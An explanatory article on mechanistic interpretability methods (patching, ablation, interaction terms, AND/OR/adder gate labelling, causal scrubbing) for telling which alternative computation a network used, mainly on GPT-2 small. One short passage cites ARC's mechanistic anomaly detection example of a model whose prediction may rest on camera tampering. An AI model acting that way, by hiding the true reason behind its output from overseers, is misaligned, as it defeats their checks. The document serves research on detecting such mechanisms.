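# Testing which of several alternative computations a neural network performs on a given input

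## How one output can have several possible computations behind it

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by working out the computations inside it. An explanation usually covers one behaviour, such as a language model supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. Often the network can produce that behaviour in more than one way. It may use different algorithms on different inputs, run several computations at once, or have a backup that acts only when the main computation fails. The explanation then contains an "or", and a researcher studying a particular input will want to know which of the alternatives the network used on it.

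A simple example is the logical circuit C(x) = A(x) OR B(x), where A and B each test the input x and return 0 or 1. If C(x) = 1, then A alone, B alone, or both returned 1, and the output is the same in all three cases. In a circuit this small, anyone can look up A(x) and B(x) to see which case occurred. A trained network has no labels for A and B, and each may be spread over thousands of numbers, so a researcher has to find them before testing which returned 1.

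Two computations inside the network, A and B, are *alternatives* if each could produce the output in question. An explanation of the form "this behaviour arises through A or B" is a *disjunctive explanation*, and it can list more than two alternatives.

### The parts of a transformer

Most experiments on this subject use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each one. Each layer in turn reads from this vector and adds its results back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers added. Each layer has *attention heads*, which move information between positions. A head working at one token puts most of its weight on a few earlier tokens and copies information from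 them. Each layer also has an *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which works on every position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final position's vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) supplied an example that much later work reuses. It studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two scores, called the *logit difference*, averaged 3.56.

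A *component* is any part of the network that a researcher can change separately from the rest. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the usual choices, which include whole-layer outputs, MLPs, attention heads, single neurons, and directions in activation space, which are weighted mixtures of neurons. Researchers can also treat a connection between two components as a unit. The components and connections that researchers think are responsible for a behaviour make up its *circuit*; the one for the Mary sentence has 26 attention heads. The choice of component matters for the "or" question because an experiment that switches whole heads on and off cannot distinguish two alternatives that both run through the same head.

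### Changing one part and watching the output

Researchers test whether a component matters on a given input by changing it and seeing how the output changes. *Ablation* removes the component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. Zero is a rather arbitrary choice, because later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and switched to averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. Such an average keeps the information the sentences share, such as that a name appears in this position, but removes what varies between them, such as which name it is.

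*Activation patching* is more selective. It takes the numbers a component puts out in one run, its activation, and writes them over the same component's activation in a run on another input. The standard recipe in Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, starts from a pair of prompts. The *clean input*, "The Colosseum is in", shows the behaviour under study, since the model completes it with "Rome". The *corrupted input*, "The Louvre is in", differs only in the landmark and leads to "Paris". A researcher can then patch in either direction:

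- *Noising* puts corrupted activations into the clean run. The researcher saves, say, one MLP's output on the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt, and overwrites that MLP's output with the saved one. If "Rome" loses its lead, the original activation was necessary there.
- *Denoising* puts clean activations into the corrupted run. If overwriting the MLP's output in the Louvre run brings "Rome" back, the patched activation was sufficient to restore the answer.

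Noising and denoising can give different results, for example when C computes "A or B". If A and B both fire, noising A alone leaves C(x) at 1 because B still fires.

The choice of corrupted input also limits what the experiment can find. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts are both in English and both about location, so patching between them doesn't reveal the parts of the network that handle English or questions of location. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would reveal the parts that handle the language, but might miss those that recall "Rome".

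Mueller and colleagues write the size of such an effect as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where m is some measure of the output, such as the logit difference, z is the component, z₁ is its natural value on input x, and z₂ is the value the researcher forces on it. The formula is for a single input. Papers commonly average it over a dataset, and the average no longer tells anyone which component mattered on which sentence.

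### Four arrangements

At least four different arrangements can sit behind an "or", and "which one was used?" asks for something different in each.

In a *switch*, the network runs one algorithm on some inputs and another on others. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found a switch in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, and the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four heads mark "Kelly" as a second item, and a later head (number 9 in layer 9) attends to the name with that mark. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name, "Justin", comes first,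 so that mark would not help. The same late head instead receives looser cues about repeated and parallel structure.

When a network switches between computations, there is a clear answer to which one it used on each input. The wording of that answer needs some caution here, because a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. The split into two groups doesn't rely on those descriptions, but it can differ between networks. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the circuits grouped by the surface wording of the prompt instead.

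With *parallel sufficient routes*, both alternatives run on the same input, and either alone would have been enough to produce the output. This is called *overdetermination* in the literature on causation. Wang and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which two identical circuits share no parts and feed into an OR at the end. The correct answer includes both routes, but a method that must return a single route will leave one out, and which one it returns may depend on something irrelevant, like the search order.

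A *main route with a backup* is a case of *preemption*, in which one cause acts and thereby keeps a second, also sufficient, cause from acting. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads take over copying the name when researchers disable the heads that normally do it. On an undisturbed run, the network uses the main route, even though the output would have been much the same without it. A backup is easy to confuse with parallel routes because in both arrangements the output stays much the same when either route is removed. The two arrangements differ in whether the second route was already producing the output during the original run.

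The remaining arrangement is a *sum of partial contributions*, in which no component is enough alone and each moves the output part of the way. This arrangement suits transformers because their components add their outputs to a running sum. In the Mary sentence, three late heads each raise the score of "Mary" relative to "John", while two others lower it. No single head produced "Mary", so we can only ask what share each one contributed. If two components add 1 and 1.5 to a total of 2.5, their shares are 40% and 60%. When components oppose each other, a share can be negative. Contributions of +3, +2 and −1 make a total of 4, so the shares are 75%, 50% and −25%.

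Choosing between the computations by asking which component put "Mary" ahead of "John" can be misleading, because one contributor among many can look like the only one that matters when it merely happened to push the total past the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against all-or-nothing measures for roughly this reason.

How common sums are relative to AND and OR arrangements is partly an empirical question. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the connections in GPT-2 small's circuits into AND, OR and additive "gates" on three tasks, including the Mary-and-John task. The additive gates contributed most to the output. So researchers looking for the single mechanism behind a logit will often, without realizing it, be asking how much each of several mechanisms contributes.

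The same paper has a toy network that shows how close together the arrangements lie. Two heads each add 0 or 1 to a total s, and a later part of the network reads the total:

- max(0, s − 1) gives 1 only if both heads are on, so the heads form an AND;
- 1 − max(0, 1 − s) gives 1 if either or both are on, so they form an OR;
- s itself gives a sum (in this version the second head adds 1.5 instead of 1, so the total also shows which head was on).

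The AND and the OR have identical heads and differ only in the function applied to the heads' outputs. In a real network, several later components may read the same pair of heads in different ways. For example, one component could compute the OR of the two outputs while another computes their sum.

### Explanations with several levels

A useful explanation rarely lists every component at once. It names a few steps, then explains each step in more detail, and one of those details may turn out to have alternatives of its own. The result is a *layered explanation*, which one can draw as a tree of ANDs and ORs. Wang and colleagues explain the Mary sentence by a short algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one left over. Filling in the heads that they hold responsible gives a tree like this:

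```
Output "Mary"
  ALL OF
  1. Detect that "John" has occurred before
       ANY OF
       a. duplicate-token heads
       b. previous-token heads AND induction heads
  2. Turn attention away from "John"   (S-inhibition heads)
  3. Copy the name that gets attention (name-mover heads)
```

The top level is an AND because the answer needs every step. The "or" is one level down, inside step 1. On route (a), a duplicate-token head at the second "John" attends back to the first "John" and records its position. On route (b), a previous-token head at "went" records that the word before it was "John", and an induction head at the second "John" then finds that record and uses it to get the position of the first "John". Both routes pass a position to the S-inhibition heads of step 2 ("S" is for the subject, John), which keep the name-mover heads from attending to it.

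The evidence for the ANY OF is weaker than the tree suggests. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of both groups of heads together with outputs carrying altered positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. That is good evidence that the two groups together supply the position, but it does not show that either group would be enough alone. They had also found these four heads by patching each one individually and seeing a clear drop. In a strict OR, patching a single head should have done almost nothing, so the junction is probably at least partly a sum.

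Chen and colleagues sorted the connections by an automatic procedure and got yet another version of this part of the tree. In their circuit, the ANDs mostly join components with different functions. For example, an induction head needs input from both duplicate-token heads and previous-token heads. Their ORs join components with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The two accounts include the same heads but differ in the logic connecting them. Each junction in such a tree is a separate hypothesis that needs its own test.

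Layering also keeps disjunctive explanations manageable. A tree with ten independent ORs, each with two branches, contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete routes from input to output. We can find the route the network took by asking which branch was active at each OR. This takes ten questions, or fewer if some ORs sit under inactive branches.

Whether two computations count as alternatives or as one computation depends on the level of description. The theory of *causal abstraction*, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) develop it, makes this exact by giving conditions under which a simpler causal model is still accurate to a more detailed one. (A causal model is a set of variables plus rules for computing them.) The simplification can include merging variables and merging values. For example, if A and B represent the two ways of detecting a repeated name, they can be merged into one variable D,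 "a name is repeated", which is 0 when A and B are both 0, and 1 otherwise. The simpler model then no longer contains the "or". The merge is valid if every later variable that the simpler model keeps depends on A and B only through D, so that swapping (A, B) = (1,0) for (0,1) changes none of them. If a later head responds to A and ignores B, the merged model will make wrong predictions about that head.

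*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms for modular addition (clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after reaching a fixed limit) in small neural networks. Both place the numbers a and b on a circle at angles wa and wb, for some frequency w. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles, which requires multiplying coordinates, as in cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points to get a point inside the circle, then finds which pair of opposite slices contains it. This requires only absolute values, which the common building blocks of neural networks compute easily, and no multiplication of the inputs. The two algorithms are therefore different computations at this level of description.

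Two years later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looked at networks of both kinds and found a common pattern at a more abstract level. The neurons fall into clusters by frequency. In one cluster, a neuron that responds strongly to a number a also responds to a + 4 and a − 4, so it picks out an approximate, evenly spaced subset of the numbers. The clusters' combined contributions to the logits single out the answer. This is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. The question "clock or pizza?" therefore has a definite answer at the level of circles and slices, but at the level of the remainder scheme both kinds of network do the same computation.

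Merging two computations into one coarser description discards information the researcher may need, so the coarser description is not always better. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the standard example of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. A model predicts that cameras will keep showing a diamond in its vault, either because the diamond will stay there or because someone will tamper with the cameras. Merging these two reasons into "the cameras show a diamond" removes the distinction that matters, which is whether the diamond will stay in the vault or the cameras will be tampered with.

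### What the network contains and what it used

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* separates the question of which alternative mechanisms a network contains from the question of which one produced the output on a given input. Discussions of disjunctive explanations often conflate the two. Even if we know that two clearly distinct mechanisms can each lead a function f to output f(x) = 1, we may not have an efficient procedure for telling which one was responsible for a given x.

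The usual way of finding circuits invites the confusion. A researcher collects examples of a task, scores every connection on every example, averages the scores and keeps the connections that rank highest. The test of the result is its *faithfulness*, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour when everything outside it is out of action. A common measure is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing)),

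which is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole network and 0 if it does no better than a network with all of its circuit components ablated. The score can also go below 0 or above 1.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what this procedure returns when the examples do not share a mechanism. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and puzzles about which object is in which box, then looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. A circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, while one found on the boxes alone scored 0.60 on the boxes and 0.12 on addition. So the model handles the two tasks differently. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both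 of the separate circuits, 15% to the addition circuit only, 55% to the box circuit only, and 2% to neither. It was two circuits combined, but the researchers could not have told this from its high faithfulness scores.

A dataset can mix computations even when it covers a single task, where the mixing is harder to notice than with addition and box puzzles. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of each of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant still worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction only in 86, and in neither direction in 7. The one-directional results are hard to interpret because one circuit may simply contain the other. The strongest evidence of separate mechanisms comes from only the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred. Still, a faithful circuit for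 a whole task identifies at most what the network has available for that task, not which part it used on a given example.

Rates have the same limitation. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) studies how language models look up an item mentioned earlier in a prompt. A model may use the item's position on some samples and information about the entities involved on others. The paper estimates how often each mechanism operates and calls this the model's mechanism allocation. This is a good answer to the question about the network, but if the allocation were 80% positional, a researcher studying one prompt would know only the odds for that prompt and would still have to test it.

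Seeing A active on an input also doesn't rule out B, which may just be inactive on that input. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small when they disabled all the regular name-mover heads at once to check whether they had missed any, and the model still gave the right name. Tracing ordinary runs alone would have missed these eight heads. A method for identifying which computation produced a single output can only choose among the candidates it is given, so if the true one is missing, it may well pick a wrong one.

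## What patching and ablation show about AND, OR and additive structure

Once researchers have found two components that may be alternatives, they can learn how the two combine by patching them separately and together. Suppose A and B both have the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and let f(a, b) be the strength of the behaviour when A has the value a and B has the value b. Of the four combinations, the clean run gives f(1,1) and the corrupted run gives f(0,0). The other two need a patch. For example, noising A in the clean run gives f(0,1), and so does denoising B in the corrupted run.

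The table shows how far the behaviour falls from its clean level under noising, and how far it rises from its corrupted level under denoising.

| Patch | Size of the change | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise A | f(1,1) − f(0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise B | f(1,1) − f(1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise both | f(1,1) − f(0,0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Denoise A | f(1,0) − f(0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise B | f(0,1) − f(0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
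| Denoise both | f(1,1) − f(0,0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Noising A alone gives the same result for an AND as for a sum. A researcher who noises A and also denoises A can tell all three apart, because the two results are 0 and 1 for an OR, 1 and 0 for an AND, and 1 and 1 for a sum. Subtracting the denoising result from the noising result gives the *interaction term*:

I = [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

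The interaction between A and B measures how much more A matters when B is on than when B is off. It equals the output with both on, minus the output with only A on, minus the output with only B on, plus the output with both off. For the OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, since A adds nothing if B is already on. For the AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and for the sum it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

### Interaction terms in GPT-2 small

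In a real network, A interacts with many other components, so *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines B as everything that carries information around A. In a transformer, this always includes the residual stream. The formula still needs only four runs, two with a patch and two without. The formula implies that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus I, so the noising scores that most circuit studies report always include the interaction.

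They measured this for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 versions of the Mary-and-John prompt, pairing each with a corrupted prompt that has three unrelated names. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the name-mover heads, was close to an OR. Denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head, but noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, so I = −2.281. Ranking the heads by noising would put it twelfth. The heads that detect the repeated name look more like parts of an AND. Denoising one of them barely changes the logit difference, because its output is of little use while the rest of the network is still in its corrupted state, so nearly all of its noising effect is interaction.

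The sign of I doesn't identify a gate by itself. Two heads in GPT-2 small that push against the right name also have a positive I, but denoising them lowers the logit difference by about 0.8 and 1.6, whereas denoising one part of an AND does nothing. Groups of heads can behave like this too. With the 26-head circuit intact, ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit already ablated, removing the same 118 heads raised it by 1.08, so ablating all 144 heads did less damage (3.68) than ablating only the 26 (4.75). The interaction is 1.44 − (−1.08) = 2.52, but heads that help in one setting and do harm in the other don't fit an AND, an OR or a sum.

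The choice of output measure can also make additive components look like an AND or an OR. Suppose that two components each add 4 to the logit difference between two answers. If the logit difference starts at −2, it rises to 2 with one component and 6 with both, and the probability of the right answer goes from 12% to 88% to 99.8%. I is then about −0.64 when calculated on probabilities, which looks like an OR. If the logit difference starts at −6 instead, the probabilities are 0.2%, 12% and 88%, and I is about +0.64, which looks like an AND. The components did the same thing both times, and on the logit scale I is 0. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for this reason, noting that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

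These tests get harder with more than two components. In an OR with three active branches, noising any one or two changes nothing, and a researcher must noise all three to remove the behaviour. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets (2²⁶), too many to try. Adding up single-head effects doesn't solve the problem, because the total can differ from the effect of ablating the heads together. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating eleven main and backup name-mover heads together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). This is why Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, score sets of heads instead of single ones.

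### Which branch was active on one input

The first table assumed that A and B were both on in the clean run. On a particular input an OR may have only one active branch, and this is the case in which patching gives the clearest answer. The corrupted input must have both branches off, since otherwise the behaviour would still occur there. That leaves three possibilities for the clean input:

| On in the clean run | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both | Denoise A | Denoise B |
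|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only A is active, noising A removes the behaviour, which shows that the network used A. If both are active, the behaviour is overdetermined, and noising just one of them has no effect. So if noising B has no effect, B may have been off, or it may have been on while A produced the same output. Denoising can distinguish these cases, because putting B's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the behaviour if B was on in the clean run and does nothing if it was off.

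This works only if A and B don't react to each other. Under preemption, noising A switches B on and the output hardly moves.

Averaging the results of these tests over inputs can mislead. Suppose a network computes a strict OR, and of 100 clean inputs, 40 activate only A, 40 activate only B and 20 activate both. Noising A removes the behaviour on 40 inputs, so its average effect is 0.4, and so is B's. Noising both has an average effect of 1. Denoising A restores the behaviour on 60 inputs, so its average effect is 0.6, and the average interaction is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. These averages make A and B look like two contributions to a sum, with a little redundancy. But on 80 of the 100 inputs a single branch produced the behaviour, and a researcher could identify which one by examining each input separately.

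### Swapping the two inputs

A program could check whether a string of brackets is balanced by applying two tests and rejecting the string if either fails. If the clean input fails both tests and the corrupted input is balanced, the behaviour under study is rejection, and the program computes an OR because one failed test is enough for rejection. If the researcher swaps the two inputs, the behaviour under study becomes acceptance, and the same program computes an AND because it accepts a string only if both tests pass.

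In patching experiments, the swap turns noising into denoising. Noising A means copying its activation from the second string into the run on the first. After the swap, the second string is the clean input and the first is the corrupted one, so the same patch counts as denoising. Exchanging the 0s and 1s doesn't change the formula for the interaction term, but the researcher now measures acceptance instead of rejection, so the term changes from −1 to +1. Similarly, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that an OR between words in a prompt becomes an AND when masked and unmasked words trade places.

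"A and B form an OR" is a claim about the contrast between two inputs as well as about the network. A different corrupted input can make the OR disappear from the patching results. If the corrupted string fails neither test and the clean string fails just one, the other test has the same result on both strings, so patching it does nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, noising and denoising ranked the heads differently (a rank correlation of 0.509). When it only swapped the names, the two rankings nearly agreed (0.919), because most of the interaction was gone. With the swapped names, noising ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26, although one of them had ranked second with the unrelated names.

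### Searching for a circuit one component at a time

To show how this affects the search for circuits, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) imagine three components, A, B and C, in a large network. Only C connects to the output, and it computes either "A and B" or "A or B". If C computes the AND and components are patched one at a time, noising finds all three but denoising finds only C, because restoring A has no effect while B is still corrupted. If C computes the OR, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C. Heimersheim and Nanda expect ANDs where a later component depends on an earlier one, and ORs where components work in parallel, as backup heads do.

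Their longer example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding (the vector that initially represents the word) breaks the completion. Denoising restores it only at the neuron, whose clean activation already contains the result of everything before it, so a successful denoising patch doesn't show that the earlier components were unimportant. If the corrupted prompt instead changes only "Nobel", the embedding of "Peace" is the same in both runs, and the experiment identifies only the components that depend on "Nobel".

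### Sorting every connection into a gate

Chen and colleagues turned this argument into a procedure for whole circuits. They define a gate as a component, the *receiver*, together with the *senders* that feed it, and they call a sum an ADDER gate. They derive that noising recovers every connection of an AND or ADDER gate but not every connection of an OR gate, while denoising recovers every connection of an OR or ADDER gate but not every connection of an AND gate.

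What noising finds of an OR gate depends on the search method, and Chen and colleagues compare three:

- *ACDC* goes through the connections in order and permanently removes those that make little difference. In an OR with senders A₁ and A₂, noising A₁ changes nothing, so ACDC discards it and leaves it corrupted. Noising A₂ then breaks the output, as no active sender is left, so ACDC keeps A₂. In the opposite order it would have kept A₁.
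- *EAP* estimates every connection's effect from a gradient, with all other connections in their clean state. In the toy OR from the same paper, 1 − max(0, 1 − s), the curve is flat at s = 2, where both heads are on. Both estimates are therefore zero and EAP misses the whole gate.
- *EdgePruning* learns a mask over all connections at once, under pressure to keep the circuit small. It keeps one branch of the OR, and which one depends on the mask's starting values.

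The other corollary is that faithfulness and completeness can require different circuits. A circuit is *complete* if it contains everything that contributes to the behaviour, which Chen and colleagues test by removing the circuit and seeing how badly the rest of the network does. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all connections of the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate. The smallest with the best possible completeness contains all connections of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate, because cutting one connection is enough to disable an AND. Their example has six connections: an AND with two senders, an OR with two senders, and an ADDER that combines the results. Both circuits need five of the six, but the faithful one omits an OR connection and the complete one omits an AND connection.

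It follows that a researcher who optimises a circuit for faithfulness and small size will throw away all but one branch of each OR. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues look for the circuit C that minimises

D(G(x) ‖ C(x, x̃)) + D(G(x̃) ‖ C(x̃, x)),

subject to a limit on its size. Here x is the clean input, x̃ is the corrupted input, G is the full network, and D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. C(x, x̃) is a run on x in which every connection outside the circuit carries its activation from x̃. The first term is ordinary faithfulness. The second term is faithfulness with the two inputs swapped, and it works because the swap turns every OR into an AND. For example, if A₁ and A₂ feed an OR and the circuit contains only A₁, then in the second term A₂ lies outside the circuit and carries its clean value, 1. The OR fires, the output no longer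 matches the corrupted run, and the circuit is penalised until it includes A₂ as well.

One method labels gates by running a noising search and a denoising search separately and comparing the two resulting circuits. It labels a connection AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do.

### How well the gate labels hold up in GPT-2 small

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same receiver on the Mary-and-John task, 30 times for each receiver, and measured the change in the model's output. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one connection did very little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results match the definitions, but the single removals are weak evidence because a connection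 counts as OR only if the noising search found it unimportant. Comparing one removal with two is more informative because the labels don't guarantee how two connections will act together.

They also tested completeness on three tasks: Mary-and-John, a task about which years can follow a given year, and one about agreement between words such as "girls" and "themselves". They built circuits of six sizes, from 100 to 5,000 connections. At equal size, removing a circuit found by the combined search did more damage than removing one found by the noising search. The gap was widest for EAP, which, according to their theory, misses all OR gates under noising.

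The combined circuits were also more repeatable. Each search was run with 30 random seeds, and repeatability was measured by counting the connections on which each pair of circuits disagreed (the Hamming distance). For circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary-and-John task, the noising circuits found with ACDC disagreed with one another on 21.8 more connections than the combined circuits did. The difference was 89.6 connections with EdgePruning and 4.7 with EAP. These differences make sense if ORs cause the disagreement, since ACDC and EdgePruning keep an arbitrary branch of each OR and EAP keeps none. A reader who sees only one such circuit could easily mistake an effect of the search order for a property of the network.

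The combined circuits scored about the same on faithfulness as the noising circuits, and Chen and colleagues admit that this makes the combined circuits' advantage hard to demonstrate. But Corollary 2 predicts the similar scores, because the extra branches of an OR add nothing to faithfulness. A faithfulness score therefore cannot show that those branches are missing.

The finding that ORs join components with the same function fits the idea that the components are interchangeable copies. OR gates also tend to connect components in nearby layers, while ADDER gates span the longest distances and often combine the output of an early MLP with that of a later component. If this holds more widely, most ORs in a language model are between near-duplicates, and knowing which one was active on an input would be of limited interest. ORs between two different reasons for an output, which are the ones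 researchers worry about, may be rarer. The evidence comes from one small model, and the detailed comparison of functions comes from one task.

The labels can't be taken at face value, because they depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it will include ADDER connections that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these will be mislabelled as AND; if the denoising circuit is larger, ADDER connections will be mislabelled as OR. Chen and colleagues varied one circuit from 60 to 140 connections while holding the other at 100, found the fewest signs of mislabelling when the sizes were nearly equal, and then kept them similar. But if the two circuits have exactly the same number of connections, the method must label as many connections AND as OR, because the ADDER connections belong to both circuits, and the network might not contain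 equal numbers of the two.

The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER gates change with the search method. ACDC finds roughly equal numbers of all three, EAP finds far fewer ORs, and EdgePruning finds mostly ADDERs. We therefore can't infer from these figures how common ORs are in GPT-2 small.

Third, both searches average over a dataset, so they can misclassify a strict OR as an ADDER when its branches are active on different inputs, as in the example with 100 inputs. I expect this to matter most for the switches described earlier. A large share of ADDER gates is therefore not good evidence that a network mostly adds things up on each input.

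The label given to the name-mover heads can depend on the experimental set-up. Chen and colleagues find that the three main name movers feed the final output through an ADDER, whereas the interaction term that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for head 9 in layer 9 made it look like part of an OR. The two results are compatible because the experiments differ. Chen and colleagues patch a single connection and change only one name in the corrupted prompt, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch a whole head, let later heads respond, and change all the names.

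Gate labels have since had at least one practical use. *CLUE* (2025) applies them to unlearning, making a model forget selected knowledge without damaging the rest. It treats ADDER gates as ORs in the circuit for the knowledge to forget, and as ANDs in the circuit for the knowledge to keep. Both choices are cautious, because disabling an OR requires cutting every branch and preserving an AND requires keeping every branch.

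### A trained network with a known "or"

GPT-2 small comes with no answer key, so it is useful to have a trained network whose "or" researchers understood fairly well beforehand. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, studied one in 2022. It is a transformer with three layers of two heads each that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and on random strings it is right 99.99% of the time. The researchers' hypothesis was that it rejects a string if either of two tests fails. The *count test* requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The *horizon test* reads from right to left and requires that the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. Four short strings cover the possibilities:

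- "(())" passes both tests.
- "()))" fails only the count test.
- "())(" fails only the horizon test.
- "(()(" fails both.

They tested the hypothesis with causal scrubbing, a method that Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). A hypothesis about what a component computes implies that some of its activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing swaps these activations and measures whether the network still performs well. An interchange intervention instead compares the patched output with the output that a causal model predicts.

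The worked example is an OR. A network receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is above 3, and D is true if either check succeeds. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A's check succeeds on both and D is true for both, so each of these components' activations on one input should be able to replace its activation on the other. B's activations are not interchangeable, because its check succeeds only on (5, 6, 7). C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, choosing a random permitted replacement at every step, and makes all of the replacements in the same run.

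The swap at D matters most for an "or". Both checks succeed on (5, 6, 7) but only A's succeeds on (8, 0, 4), and the hypothesis implies that nothing after D depends on this difference. If the swap preserves the network's behavior, this supports merging the two alternatives into one variable, but it doesn't show which alternative was active on either input.

### What scrubbing the bracket classifier found

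The Redwood researchers first hypothesized that heads 1.0 and 2.0 (numbered by layer, then head) passed on the result of the count test and that head 2.1 passed on the result of the horizon test. This hypothesis scored 88% on a scale where 100% means scrubbing does no harm and 0% means the network does as badly as if its answers had been shuffled among the strings.

The separate outputs of the heads showed that the original hypothesis was wrong. It predicted that head 2.0 would not push towards "unbalanced" on strings that fail only the horizon test, but the head did so on about half of them. This is because it also checks whether the string begins with an opening bracket. The string ")(()" has equal numbers of both brackets and fails only the horizon test, yet head 2.0 rejects it as well, so both alternatives are active where the original hypothesis had only one. Adding this check to the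 hypothesis raised the score from 88% to 93%. The researchers noted that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing, because the test they had proposed and the one the head uses agree on most strings.

A control experiment shows that a high score can be weak evidence for a hypothesis. In a more specific version of the hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0, which tracks the proportion of opening brackets. This version scored 88%. Replacing the output of head 0.0 with its output on a random string lowered the score to 84%, so only four percentage points depended on the claim being tested.

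The horizon test was harder to explain because it contains its own OR, in which a string fails if it fails at any of up to 40 positions. The researchers tested this by taking the activation at each position from a different string with the same result at that position. One false failure signal is enough to make head 2.1 reject the string, and the scrubbed network misclassified far too many balanced strings as unbalanced. The score was 77%, and a better description of what head 0.0 computes raised it to 84%. An AND would have the reverse problem, since one missing signal would switch it off. Small errors in a hypothesis therefore affect the output more at a gate with many inputs than in a sum, where they can partly cancel.

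A higher score can also be misleading. When the researchers split the activation at each position into several terms and took each term from a different string, the score rose from 77% to 84%, even though this made the hypothesis more demanding. They concluded that the improvement was not legitimate, because mixing the terms had diluted the false alarms. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most, which would expose cases like this.

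With the detailed accounts of both tests combined, the score was 72%, which corresponds to a loss of 1.22. That is worse than the loss of 0.573 for a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced". The researchers still thought the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed network is very confident and so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. They expected that recalibrating its confidence would reduce the loss considerably.

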